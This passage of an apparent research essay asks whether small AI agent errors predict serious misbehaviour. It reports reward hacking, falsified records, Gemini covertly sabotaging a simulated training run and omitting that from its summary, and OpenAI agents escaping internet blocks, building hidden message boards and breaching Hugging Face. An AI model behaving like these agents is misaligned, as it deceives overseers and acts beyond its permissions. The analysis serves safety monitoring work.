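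Anthropic found more sabotage and lying when the instructions strictly prohibited cheating. This may be because a model learns to break rules if it cheats despite a prohibition, but learns only a technique if it cheats with permission. If so, whether an agent knows it is doing something wrong could matter more than the size of the fault.

Other researchers couldn't repeat Anthropic's experiment exactly, because they had neither its models nor its training tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a version built at the UK's AI Security Institute with four openly available models. The researchers trained the models on programming problems with three built-in loopholes. In one setup, they described the loopholes in the instructions and asked the model not to use them. In another, they first trained the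 models on about 70,000 invented blog posts, news articles and other documents that described the loopholes.

All four models learned to cheat when the instructions described the loopholes. When they had only the documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models didn't. Golechha and colleagues gave the cheating models six tests of wider misalignment, including one of whether a model would frame a colleague (Frame Colleague). The table shows the results for the Olmo models that learned from documents.

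| Model and run | Misaligned answers, average of six tests | Frame Colleague | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

Five-sixths of the smaller model's score in its first run, which looks like the clearest case of spread, comes from a single test. The model's rate on that test was 65% in one run and 39% in the other, though the runs differed only in their random starting conditions. Someone who knew only that a model had learned to cheat would have had little idea how it would do on the other tests.

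Cheating may not have caused all the misalignment either. Golechha and colleagues compared these models with counterparts trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed. The larger Olmo model was clearly more misaligned than its counterpart. The difference was less clear for the first run of the smaller Olmo model, because its counterpart had also become more misaligned. The larger Olmo and GPT-OSS models had already become more misaligned after training on the documents, before they had cheated. In another set of runs, which accidentally combined the documents with the instructions, the larger GPT-OSS model learned to cheat, but its misalignment score fell.

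Golechha and colleagues also found that some models tried to solve the problem honestly in their written reasoning and then cheated anyway. This happened more when a training setting kept the model closer to its original behaviour. They suggest that such a model may have memorised the cheat without thinking of it as cheating, which could be why the fault spread less. They haven't tested this explanation, but it would fit the idea that misconduct spreads more when a model knows it is misbehaving than when it acts from habit.

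Højmark and colleagues examined two other cheating models, which Redwood had made from gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 using reinforcement learning alone, with no documents about loopholes. Redwood found that the models also cheated on unfamiliar tasks, especially coding tasks similar to those in training. But on the six tests from Anthropic's experiment, they showed almost no new misalignment. Training them under stern warnings that cheating was evil made no difference, which counts against the idea that breaking an explicit prohibition is enough to make misconduct spread.

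Yet learning to cheat had also changed the models' behaviour beyond coding. The model made from gpt-oss-120b had become much more inclined to do whatever it believed a grader wanted, with its grader gap rising from 33 to 86 percentage points. The gap grew far less in the Kimi model, which had also learned to cheat less thoroughly.

A model that learns to cheat can therefore cheat in other situations where it can win approval, without developing the goal of harming people. The danger from such a model would depend on what its grader rewards. It might falsify a safety report if it believed that only a finished report would earn reward, even if it never sabotaged a project out of hostility.

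### Do the models that falsify most also break other rules most?

Training experiments deliberately give a model a fault. Researchers can check whether the faults occur together in ordinary models by testing several models for both. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven openly available models one set of tasks in which the models could submit false records and another in which they could use a risky tool, and varied the conditions in both sets.

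One task was to report an album's sales to journalists. The normal rule required the model to use the sales records. An alternative rule supplied a figure of 50,000 from a distribution ledger, which didn't match the actual sales. Across five scenarios like this, such alternative rules raised the average rate of false records from 1.2% to 24.8%. Of the 420 runs under these rules, 104 ended with a false record, 106 with an accurate one and 210 with a refusal.

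The seven models' instructions gave them a reason to falsify the record, and their character had not become less honest. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the models may just have been following instructions that came with a justification. A company that wrote its reporting rules this way could get many false reports from a model that was accurate elsewhere. Those reports would be better evidence about the company than about the model, as in the same-organisation claim.

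In the other set of tasks, each model had a normal tool and a risky one that it had been warned about. Qi and colleagues compared a temporary failure of the normal tool with a permanent one. Models used the risky tool more after the permanent failure in 18 of 21 comparisons (seven models in three scenarios), and less in none. Telling models what was at stake, such as a financial incentive, had no consistent effect on either kind of misconduct.

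Qi and colleagues don't rank the models on both kinds of misconduct, but their counts allow one comparison. The figures for the risky tool come from the cybersecurity scenario.

| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| False records | 316 of 1,140 runs (28%) | 158 of 1,110 runs (14%) |
| Risky tool used, temporary failure | 0 of 102 runs | 73 of 102 runs (72%) |
| Risky tool used, permanent failure | 42 of 102 runs (41%) | 84 of 102 runs (82%) |

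DeepSeek V4 Flash falsified records about twice as often as GLM-5.3 but used the risky tool half as often, or never. Anyone judging by false records would have wrongly expected DeepSeek V4 Flash to be more likely to take a forbidden route. But in this scenario only, the tool list described the risky tool as applied under an authorised change request. GLM-5.3 may have concluded that it had permission, which would make its behaviour closer to a misreading than to deliberate rule-breaking.

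A ranking of all seven models would not settle the question either. With seven data points, a correlation has to be about 0.75 or higher for us to be reasonably confident it isn't due to chance. If the observed correlation were 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. The models also come from only four families, and models in the same family may share data and training methods, so they are not seven independent cases.

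The study does contain one hint that the same factor influences both behaviours. When Qi and colleagues told models that the task was part of an evaluation, the average rate of false records fell from 32.4% to 25.4% in the version of the task where models used tools. When the failure was permanent, models also used the risky tool less in 13 of 21 comparisons. Both changes fit the idea that models behave better when they think they are being assessed. But the effect was weak, and only three of the 13 decreases in risky tool use were clearly more than chance. When the failure was temporary, telling models about the evaluation raised their use of the risky tool as often as it lowered it.

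### Which small errors could share a cause with serious ones?

Of the small errors, knowing misstatements most plausibly share a cause with serious misbehaviour. An agent that makes one puts the appearance of success ahead of the truth, and the same priority could lead it to falsify an important report or conceal damage it has done. Cheating on a task is also a plausible case, particularly if the agent hides it, because the experiments show that cheating can spread to new tasks and make a model more dependent on graders. They give much weaker evidence that cheating leads to hostility or sabotage.

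Motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, may also produce both small and large faults. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, and attributed them to recklessness and this kind of reasoning. It had seen milder versions of both. In a simulated business, for example, Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for fixing prices after describing the practice as unethical. Greenblatt describes agents that invented time limits to justify stopping early, and they may have been reasoning in a similar way.

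Anthropic concluded that the incidents were more severe than its earlier cases but not a new kind of failure. This supports a shared pattern of behaviour but doesn't identify a cause in training. Anthropic looked for a single root cause of the biased reasoning and couldn't identify one. It found examples during reinforcement learning, but they didn't become more common as training went on. If Greenblatt's explanation applied directly to biased reasoning, we would expect training to have strengthened that reasoning.

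An agent that makes an error because it misread something or didn't know something has nothing to hide. For example, it may mistake a syntax checker's output for a test result. Such mistakes can be a sign that the agent will cause accidents, but they are almost no evidence of whether it would deceive its user.

Fabrications and careless overstatements could belong to either group. A model may invent a user's answer because it has lost track of the conversation, or because it learned in training that continuing looks better than admitting a tool has failed. To find out which, a developer can look for a pattern across many runs, or change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes.

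Counting errors in both directions can help separate misreading from a bias towards good news. An agent that only misreads test results should sometimes report a failure when the tests passed. If it reports 20 failures as passes and 18 passes as failures, poor reading is a reasonable explanation. If it reports 38 failures as passes and never makes the opposite mistake, it is probably biased towards reporting success. The comparison needs similar numbers of passing and failing tests, because an agent whose tests nearly always fail has few chances to report a pass as a failure.

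A developer can also ask the agent, as Greenblatt did. If it immediately admits that it hasn't run the tests, it had access to the relevant information, though it may have realised this only when it reread the log. If it continues to point to the syntax checker, it has probably misunderstood the output. The developer can also change what the agent believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. If a model can't understand a test result, believing that the grader values honesty shouldn't change that, though it might make the model try harder.

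As models become more capable, they should misread fewer results and know more basic facts, but also become more able to carry out complicated deceptions. If a company combined every kind of small error in one total, that total could therefore fall while the risk of sabotage rose. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable work, but he expected similar ones to persist on tasks that are very hard to check. Progress on ordinary coding tasks would not show that developers had corrected the underlying incentive.

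### A careful deceiver may leave few small errors

All this assumes that a dangerous agent's faults will be visible. But an agent that was deliberately hiding something would have good reason to keep its ordinary reports accurate, because a user who noticed a trivial false claim might start checking the rest of its work.

Lynch and colleagues saw something similar in a simulation where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a project it had objected to. The team planned a training run to remove certain features from an AI model. Gemini noted in its reasoning that cancelling the run would alert people, so it secretly supplied a file of zeros that made the procedure do nothing. In its summary, Gemini reported that the run had completed successfully, that training had been stable and that the new version had been saved, but it did not mention the replacement file.

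A reviewer who checked only for false statements would have found little wrong with that summary. The same was true of the agent that switched off an approval rule to merge its own work. Gemini admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked specific questions, including whether the summary had left out any local changes.

Gemini sabotaged the project covertly in 11 of 20 runs. Of the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 did anything covert, in one of its 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues searched for a scenario that would produce such behaviour and adjusted it partly by trying it on Gemini, so these numbers don't estimate how often sabotage like this happens in real work. But the runs show that an agent can commit serious deception without first making a series of careless claims.

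The log contained both the plan and the replacement of the file, so Gemini was not an especially careful deceiver. A more careful agent might avoid writing down its reasons or wait until it could act without leaving a trace. Redwood Research's essay describes a hypothetical situation, which Greenblatt calls "Lurkville", in which AI models are scheming but nobody has caught them. From the outside, it would look the same as one in which the models were trustworthy.

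METR raised the same problem, warning that a future model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection. Greenblatt suggests that developers could rule out this explanation if they were confident that a model couldn't scheme without getting caught, for example because it couldn't keep a deception consistent or do enough hidden reasoning. Developers would have to test what the model can conceal to gain that confidence.

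## Did small warnings precede the serious AI incidents of 2026?

Small warnings preceded the best-documented of these incidents, the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's agents had been overstepping their limits for two months by then, and staff had noticed at least three times. But the recorded warnings were unauthorised actions, and there is no evidence that overclaims or confabulations gave an earlier sign.

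### From a missing file to a breach

The trouble began with tasks that agents couldn't do. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but it had no internet access. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to get online through an internal software store, one of the few services it could reach. It failed, but left a stray file behind.

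On 12 May, another agent needed a missing file and left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until the store became a message board for agents that were supposed to work separately.

By 26 May, agents had used the store to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed the forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the store. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit security flaws. They also found that agents were using the store to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

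Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the store and it stopped working. Responders investigated and discovered the takeover. They fixed the weakness they found and rebuilt the store, which also erased the messages. OpenAI believed it had solved the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*. Tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board by a different method.

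Between 11 and 13 July, agents breached Hugging Face, ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how ExploitGym scored them.

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the breach to its own agents until 20 July, after another internal alert.

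### What kind of warnings were these?

| What agents did | Days before the breach | Did staff notice at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a block on internet access (8 May) | 64 | No response recorded |
| Left a note for other agents (12 May) | 60 | No response recorded |
| Reached the internet (26 May) | 46 | Yes, one team |
| Took control of the software store (26 June) | 15 | Partly, after an alert the next day |
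| Overloaded the store (4 July) | 7 | Yes |
| Reached the internet again and rebuilt the message board (8 July) | 3 | No |

In each case, agents acted without permission or caused damage. These events resemble the missed railway signals that share causes with train crashes. As in the breach, the hazard was that agents got out of the environment meant to contain them. Often, also as in the breach, an agent was stuck on a task and looked for another way to finish it.

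The early events also helped cause the later ones. Agents used the first message board to share ways of getting online. OpenAI found the agents that built the second board came from a model it had trained while the first was in use. Even if nobody could have predicted the breach at the time, shutting down the first board in May might therefore have made it less likely.

The later warnings were hardly small, since agents that take administrator control of a shared company system have arguably already seriously misbehaved. Similarly, in American mines, the strongest predictor of a death was an earlier injury that had permanently disabled someone.

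Counting small events might not have revealed the growing danger. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly level. But the more serious kinds, such as sharing data with agents that shouldn't have had it, had risen sharply.

The incident is also some evidence for the same-run claim, that an early fault signals worse behaviour later in the run. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

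An agent's presence on the board was therefore a strong sign of what it would do next. But agents also joined the attack through the board, where they learned about it and organised it. Wijk and colleagues analysed only agents that had used the board, so their figures can't show how often other agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Did false statements come first?

OpenAI doesn't report any overclaims or confabulations that foreshadowed the breach. The closest case it describes is an agent that cheated in training. The agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. Instead, it gained access to the original, submitted a copy as its own answer and received a reward for it. The submission gave a false impression of the agent's work, but OpenAI doesn't describe any false statement accompanying it.

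This is weak evidence that the agents' earlier reports were accurate, because nobody seems to have checked. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 logs for twelve kinds of behaviour, including attempts to deceive people and tamper with records, but not for overclaims or confabulations. Almost all the logs dated from 7 July or later, too late to cover what agents reported in May and June.

The falsehoods that agents produced during the incident were part of the misconduct itself. Agents faked command results in at least 96 logs while testing a way to fool the scorer, and one agent labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as temporary diagnostics.

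Agents also made at least one careless error. On 9 July, an agent confidently predicted, on very little evidence, when a wave of computer resets would occur, and other agents soon showed that the prediction was wrong. This is almost no evidence about whether such errors come before serious misbehaviour, because it is a single case and agents were already working together to cheat when it happened.

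After the attack, Wijk and colleagues analysed the logs using GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had powered about 5% of the agents involved. One of their agents reported nonexistent differences between two sets of logs. They didn't notice it lying, but weren't confident that they would have. So the same model can both confabulate and take part in serious misbehaviour. To show that one predicts the other, researchers would also need to know how often models confabulate without seriously misbehaving.

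In their written reasoning, many agents openly described what they were doing. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were taking part. These agents knew they were crossing a limit, so their behaviour was very different from confabulation.

Overclaiming might even be an alternative to crossing boundaries. An agent that can't complete a task can admit it, pretend to have finished or look for a forbidden way to finish. Pretending usually ends the run, while an agent that keeps trying has more time to do damage. A more persistent model could therefore make fewer overclaims about impossible tasks and still be more dangerous. Nobody has tested this, but if it's true, it would be a problem for a warning system that relied on false reports.

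Task difficulty was a much clearer sign of trouble. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Before starting a test, developers could look for tasks that no model has solved, without waiting for an agent to make an error.

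### What OpenAI learned from smaller failures

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes lesser failures that the company did act on. OpenAI published it on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. The paper concerns a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which a limited number of staff had been using internally.

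In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public challenge to improve the training of a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the challenge's instructions said to submit them to a public website. The model followed the challenge's instructions and spent an hour finding a way past the controls that should have stopped it. Earlier models had given up when they met the same obstacle.

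In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a security scanner that blocked it. It told the user it was doing so.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained this model to remember them better. It also gave users more control and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. OpenAI reports that better test results led to safer behaviour when staff used the model again, and that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring access.

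This is encouraging evidence that developers can learn from small failures. But OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement, and it changed the model, the monitoring and the users' controls at the same time. The tests may therefore have identified a better model, or the new monitor may have stopped bad behaviour that the model still attempted.

OpenAI also replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of its unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one of these, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. "Near miss" might be a better description, because the command could have done more damage if it had run.

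None of this shows that the small failures predicted a larger one, because OpenAI intervened and nobody knows what the model would otherwise have done. OpenAI also didn't apply the lessons everywhere. Its monitors read agents' reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but they weren't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

### How clear were the warnings at the time?

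People who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how it had ended, giving each a different ending, and asked everyone how likely each outcome had been on the evidence in the account. People gave a higher probability to the ending they had heard, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

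Responders to the alert of 27 June traced suspicious activity to a test in which agents were supposed to hack things. In hindsight, the alert looks like an obvious reason to stop the test. But such a test will produce many alarming but harmless signals, so letting it continue may have seemed reasonable. It was still a serious mistake if staff had no good way to tell permitted hacking from an attempt to leave the test.

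OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which means that failing to respond was an error. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* took the harsher view, reporting that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

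The attack surprised one of the independent investigators (Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). This counts against the idea that any expert would have expected it. But outside experts didn't know about the message board in May or the alert in June, so their surprise doesn't excuse people who did.

The best protection against hindsight bias is to count the warnings that led to nothing. Suppose a company runs 500 experiments in a year. Agents overstep a minor limit in 100 of them, and one of those 100 ends in a breach. An investigator who starts from the breach will find a warning, but 99 identical warnings were followed by nothing serious. If agents had overstepped the limit in only two experiments, and one of those had ended in the breach, the same warning would have been a good reason to stop all the experiments. The investigator can't tell these two cases apart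 from the history of the breach alone.

OpenAI hasn't published such a count. It did find that some of its other models had improvised ways to communicate during training, though only rarely. Researchers there told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, so the sign was not unique to the days before the breach. The first message board existed for almost eight weeks before OpenAI erased it, with no known breach on the scale of July's in that time. Anyone who had predicted each day during that period that such a breach would follow within three days would have been wrong every time.

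In another event on 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI lists this episode among the key events before the July breach, though it has no evidence that the two were connected. The episode looks like a warning because we know what happened later, but it could equally be counted as a similar event that didn't lead to a major breach.

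The same caution applies to OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved its monitors to detect the same kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. To judge whether they give useful early warning, we would also need to know how many other alerts they would have raised in the same weeks and how well they would detect an incident that unfolded differently.

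Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests, but these incidents provide even less evidence about what preceded them. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a commentary from August 2026, notes that Anthropic found its first three cases by reviewing its data after OpenAI's announcement. A company that overlooked the incidents probably also overlooked many of the smaller events before them.

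The commentary also lists public warnings that drew little reaction, starting with Chinese state hackers' use of Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025. Many of these involved people using AI to attack others, which is a different hazard. The closest match to an agent exceeding its instructions came in April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed in a 244-page document that its Claude Mythos Preview model had broken out of a restricted environment and posted on public web pages without instructions to do so.

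### Why people discount warnings

People can stop heeding even a clear warning if they see it often. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Engineers hadn't expected this, but they analysed the damage and concluded that the risk was acceptable. Each safe return then made the next case of damage easier to accept. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that staff had gradually changed their idea of what was normal, rather than knowingly gambling with the crew's lives.

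Something similar could happen with AI agents. Developers see models cheat on tests so often that one more attempt to reach a forbidden tool may seem routine. The decision of 27 June fits this explanation, because responders knew about the message board and the test continued anyway. But one decision isn't enough to establish that standards had slipped over time, and OpenAI hasn't published what the staff were thinking.

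The response to the July outage suggests a different problem, which is that warnings didn't reach the people in charge. OpenAI writes that the leaders of the response didn't know that the message board existed or how significant the agents' communication was. Clearer rules for passing on concerns would help in that case, but would help less if the people who received the warnings had come to see them as normal.

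People may also treat a lucky escape as evidence of safety. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in experiments published in 2008. In one, people judged a manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. The manager made the same decisions in each case, but people rated the lucky manager much more like the successful manager than the failed one. In another, people decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm that might damage it. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to take the risk, although everyone had the same estimate of the danger.

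Near misses don't always have this effect. Dillon and Tinsley, in later work with Matthew Cronin, found that people became more careful when the description of a near miss emphasised how close it had come to disaster, and less careful when it emphasised that nothing bad had happened.

OpenAI's staff could have seen the July outage as reassurance or as a warning. They had found the intruding agents, fixed the flaw and rebuilt the store, with no known harm to customers, which would have made it seem safe to resume testing. But the agents had controlled the store, an important internal system, for more than a week, and staff discovered this only after the agents overloaded it. If the agents had used the store a little less heavily, OpenAI might not have found the takeover when it did.

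## How well would overclaims have to predict to be a useful alarm?

Suppose a company's agents carry out a million runs in a year, ten of which involve serious misbehaviour, and they overclaim in 50% of those ten and 10% of the rest. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published real ones, and they assume a stronger link between overclaiming and serious misbehaviour than researchers have yet shown. Even so, an alarm that went off at every overclaim would go off about 100,000 times, and only five of those alarms would be for runs with serious misbehaviour.

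| | Serious runs | Ordinary runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaim | 5 | 99,999 | 100,004 |
| No overclaim | 5 | 899,991 | 899,996 |

The alarm catches five of the ten serious runs but also raises about 100,000 false alarms. A run with an overclaim is therefore about five times as likely as the average run to involve serious misbehaviour, but the chance is still only about 1 in 20,000, up from 1 in 100,000.

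### Why a rare event produces so many false alarms

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a run is serious once we know that it contains an overclaim. The vertical bar means "given":

P(serious | overclaim) = P(overclaim | serious) × P(serious) ÷ P(overclaim)

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.00001 ÷ 0.100004, or about 0.00005. The rule is easier to use with odds:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

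The likelihood ratio is the share of serious runs that set off the alarm divided by the share of ordinary runs that do, here 50% ÷ 10% = 5. Before the alarm, the odds that a run is serious are about 1 to 100,000, so an alarm would need a likelihood ratio of about 100,000 to be right half the times it went off. An alarm that met this standard and caught half of the serious runs could go off in only 5 of the 999,990 ordinary ones.

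Catching more of the serious runs would hardly help. If all ten contained an overclaim, only about one alarm in 10,000 would be right. To raise that share much, the company would have to cut the number of alarms in ordinary runs.

The same alarm could look excellent in a test. If researchers tried it on 500 serious and 500 ordinary runs, it would go off in 250 of the serious runs and 50 of the ordinary ones, so 83% of its alarms would be right. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that misbehaviour is generally far more common in benchmarks than in real use, so the share of correct alarms in a benchmark is a poor guide to the share in practice.

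### Counting only knowing, repeated misstatements

A narrower alarm might go off only when an agent makes at least two statements that its own reasoning shows it knew to be false. Suppose this happens in 0.1% of ordinary runs and 30% of serious ones. The alarm would catch three serious runs and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 330 would be right. That share is 60 times higher than before, but the alarm now misses seven serious runs instead of five.

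Figures from ChatGPT suggest that 0.1% is optimistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misbehaved in about 700,000 real conversations. In 0.322% of replies, it presented information as true although its reasoning indicated otherwise. If such falsehoods were independent, about 6% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one, but only about 0.2% two or more. Waiting for a second falsehood before raising the alarm would therefore avoid most false alarms. But a model that misleads a user once may be more likely to do it again in the same conversation, which would raise the 0.2%. Agents working on long tasks may also behave differently from a chatbot.

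The 30% is a guess, and it could be much too high if the agents that do the most damage keep their reports accurate, as Gemini largely did when it sabotaged a simulated project.

### Choosing which logs to read

A weak alarm can still help a company decide where to look first. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues in which people could review only 2% of runs. In practice, how many false alarms a company can handle depends on how many logs people have time to read. With a million runs, a 2% limit would allow 20,000 logs. Choosing them at random from all runs would give the company about a one in five chance of including any of the ten serious runs, while choosing them at random from the runs with an overclaim would include one on average.

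A yes-or-no alarm would leave the company with about 100,000 flagged runs and no way to rank them, so the company couldn't improve it by making it stricter. A score that separated knowing falsehoods from slight exaggerations would let reviewers start with the worst overclaims.

If reading a log takes $100 of a person's time, finding one serious run would cost $10 million if people read logs at random, $2 million if they read only logs with an overclaim, and about $33,000 if they read only logs with knowing, repeated misstatements. Reading is worth the money if finding a serious run saves more than it costs, for instance because the company can close a security hole before anyone else uses it.

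The calculation changes if an AI reviews the logs before people do. Suppose it reads each log for 50 cents, recognises 80% of serious misbehaviour and wrongly refers 0.1% of ordinary runs to people, who read those logs for $100 each.

| Logs the AI reviewer reads | Serious runs found | Logs people read | Total cost | Cost per serious run found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with an overclaim | 4 | 104 | $60,400 | $15,100 |
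| All of them | 8 | 1,008 | $600,800 | $75,100 |

Starting from overclaims makes each serious run five times cheaper to find but misses half of them. Finding the other four would cost about $135,000 each. A company that expected to lose more than that from an undiscovered serious run should have the AI reviewer read every log. Overclaims would then only help it decide which logs to read first, with half of the serious runs in the first tenth. Overclaims therefore become less valuable for choosing logs as AI review gets cheaper. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that the company already reviews its internal agents' activity in several automated stages before people respond.

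### Deciding whether to hold back a model version

Overclaims may be more useful for judging a model version than a single run, because a developer can measure a version's overclaim rate precisely. If agents overclaim in 10% of 10,000 test runs, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, so a rise to 12% in the next version would be clear. The same runs would provide almost no direct evidence about serious misbehaviour, because if it occurred in 1 in 100,000 runs, the developer would have a 90% chance of seeing none.

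Suppose the developer had good evidence that such a rise doubled serious misbehaviour, from 10 to 20 runs in a million, and that each serious run cost $500,000. Over a million runs, the new version would cost an extra $5 million. Spending $2 million on a delay and more training would be worthwhile if it removed the added risk. But if the developer thought there was only a 20% chance that the link was real, the expected saving would fall to $1 million, which is less than the $2 million spent. The value of the warning therefore depends heavily on how strong the evidence for the link is.

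There is some reason to doubt that one rate can represent a version's honesty. Williams and colleagues measured several kinds of false statement in two successive ChatGPT models:

| False statement | GPT-5.2, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Presents information that its reasoning indicates is untrue | 268 | 322 |
| Claims to have completed the task or answered the question | 256 | 259 |
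| Misstates or invents what a tool returned | 65 | 207 |
| Claims to be working in the background | 16 | 8 |

False statements about tools tripled, false claims of completion barely changed, and false claims of background work halved. A developer tracking only claims of completion would have missed the other two changes. If the rates of such closely related falsehoods can change independently, a developer can't assume that any of them rises and falls with sabotage.

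Some of these changes may have little to do with the models. Across the categories that Williams and colleagues tracked, the typical rate varied more over the weeks one version was in use than from one version to the next. Users' requests and OpenAI's instructions to the model could both have changed in that time.

### Why the link is hard to establish

A researcher could test whether model versions that overclaim more also do more serious harm by comparing the two rates across ten versions. The correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to meet the usual standard for statistical significance, which is that chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If the true correlation were 0.5, which would make overclaims a fairly useful guide, the study would have only about a 30% chance of detecting it. The researcher would need 29 versions for an 80% chance.

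Even this assumes that the researcher knows each version's rate of serious misbehaviour. If a version produces about ten serious runs, chance will typically move the count up or down by about three. This noise tends to make a real correlation look weaker than it is.

Comparing groups of runs is also difficult. Suppose agents misbehave seriously in 10 of a million runs without an overclaim and in 20 of a million runs with one. If the two groups were equally risky, each of the 30 serious runs would be equally likely to fall in either group, like a coin toss. Thirty tosses split 20 to 10, or more unevenly, about 10% of the time, so this apparent doubling of the risk isn't statistically significant, though a split of 21 to 9 would be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling, a researcher would need about 70 serious runs, which would take nearly five million runs to produce.

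A strong link would be much easier to detect. In the opening example, five of the ten serious runs contained an overclaim. If overclaims were unrelated to serious misbehaviour, we would expect only one such run in ten, and the chance of seeing five or more would be about 0.2%. A company with ten well-documented serious runs might therefore already have enough evidence to detect a link this strong, provided it didn't use overclaims to find those runs.

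A record with no serious misbehaviour only puts a rough upper limit on how often an agent misbehaves seriously. If the probability of serious misbehaviour is p in each run, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians treat 3/n as the highest plausible rate after zero events in n runs, a guideline called the "rule of three". After 100,000 clean runs, the true rate could still plausibly be 3 in 100,000, three times the rate in the opening example.

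The rule holds only if reviewers would have noticed every serious run. If they would have noticed only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. Williams and colleagues allowed for missed cases when they calculated how common a new type of misbehaviour would have to be for them to be confident of finding it. They assumed that their automated reviewers would reliably notice a type only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. With 700,000 conversations, their threshold was about 1 in 35,000, nearly seven times what the rule of three would give.

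The rule also assumes that runs are independent, which they often aren't. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but they organised it together, so for most statistical purposes it is one event. Counting it as 700 would make the evidence look far stronger than it is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* has the same problem, because one user's sessions supply almost half of its severe cases.

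### Forecasting a rare behaviour from small samples of it

When serious events are scarce, researchers can estimate how likely each one was, even if it didn't happen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this for requests to an AI model. Most harmful requests have a small chance of success. If a model refuses a request 9,999 times in 10,000, a single test will probably record a refusal, but the request still has a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance the elicitation probability.

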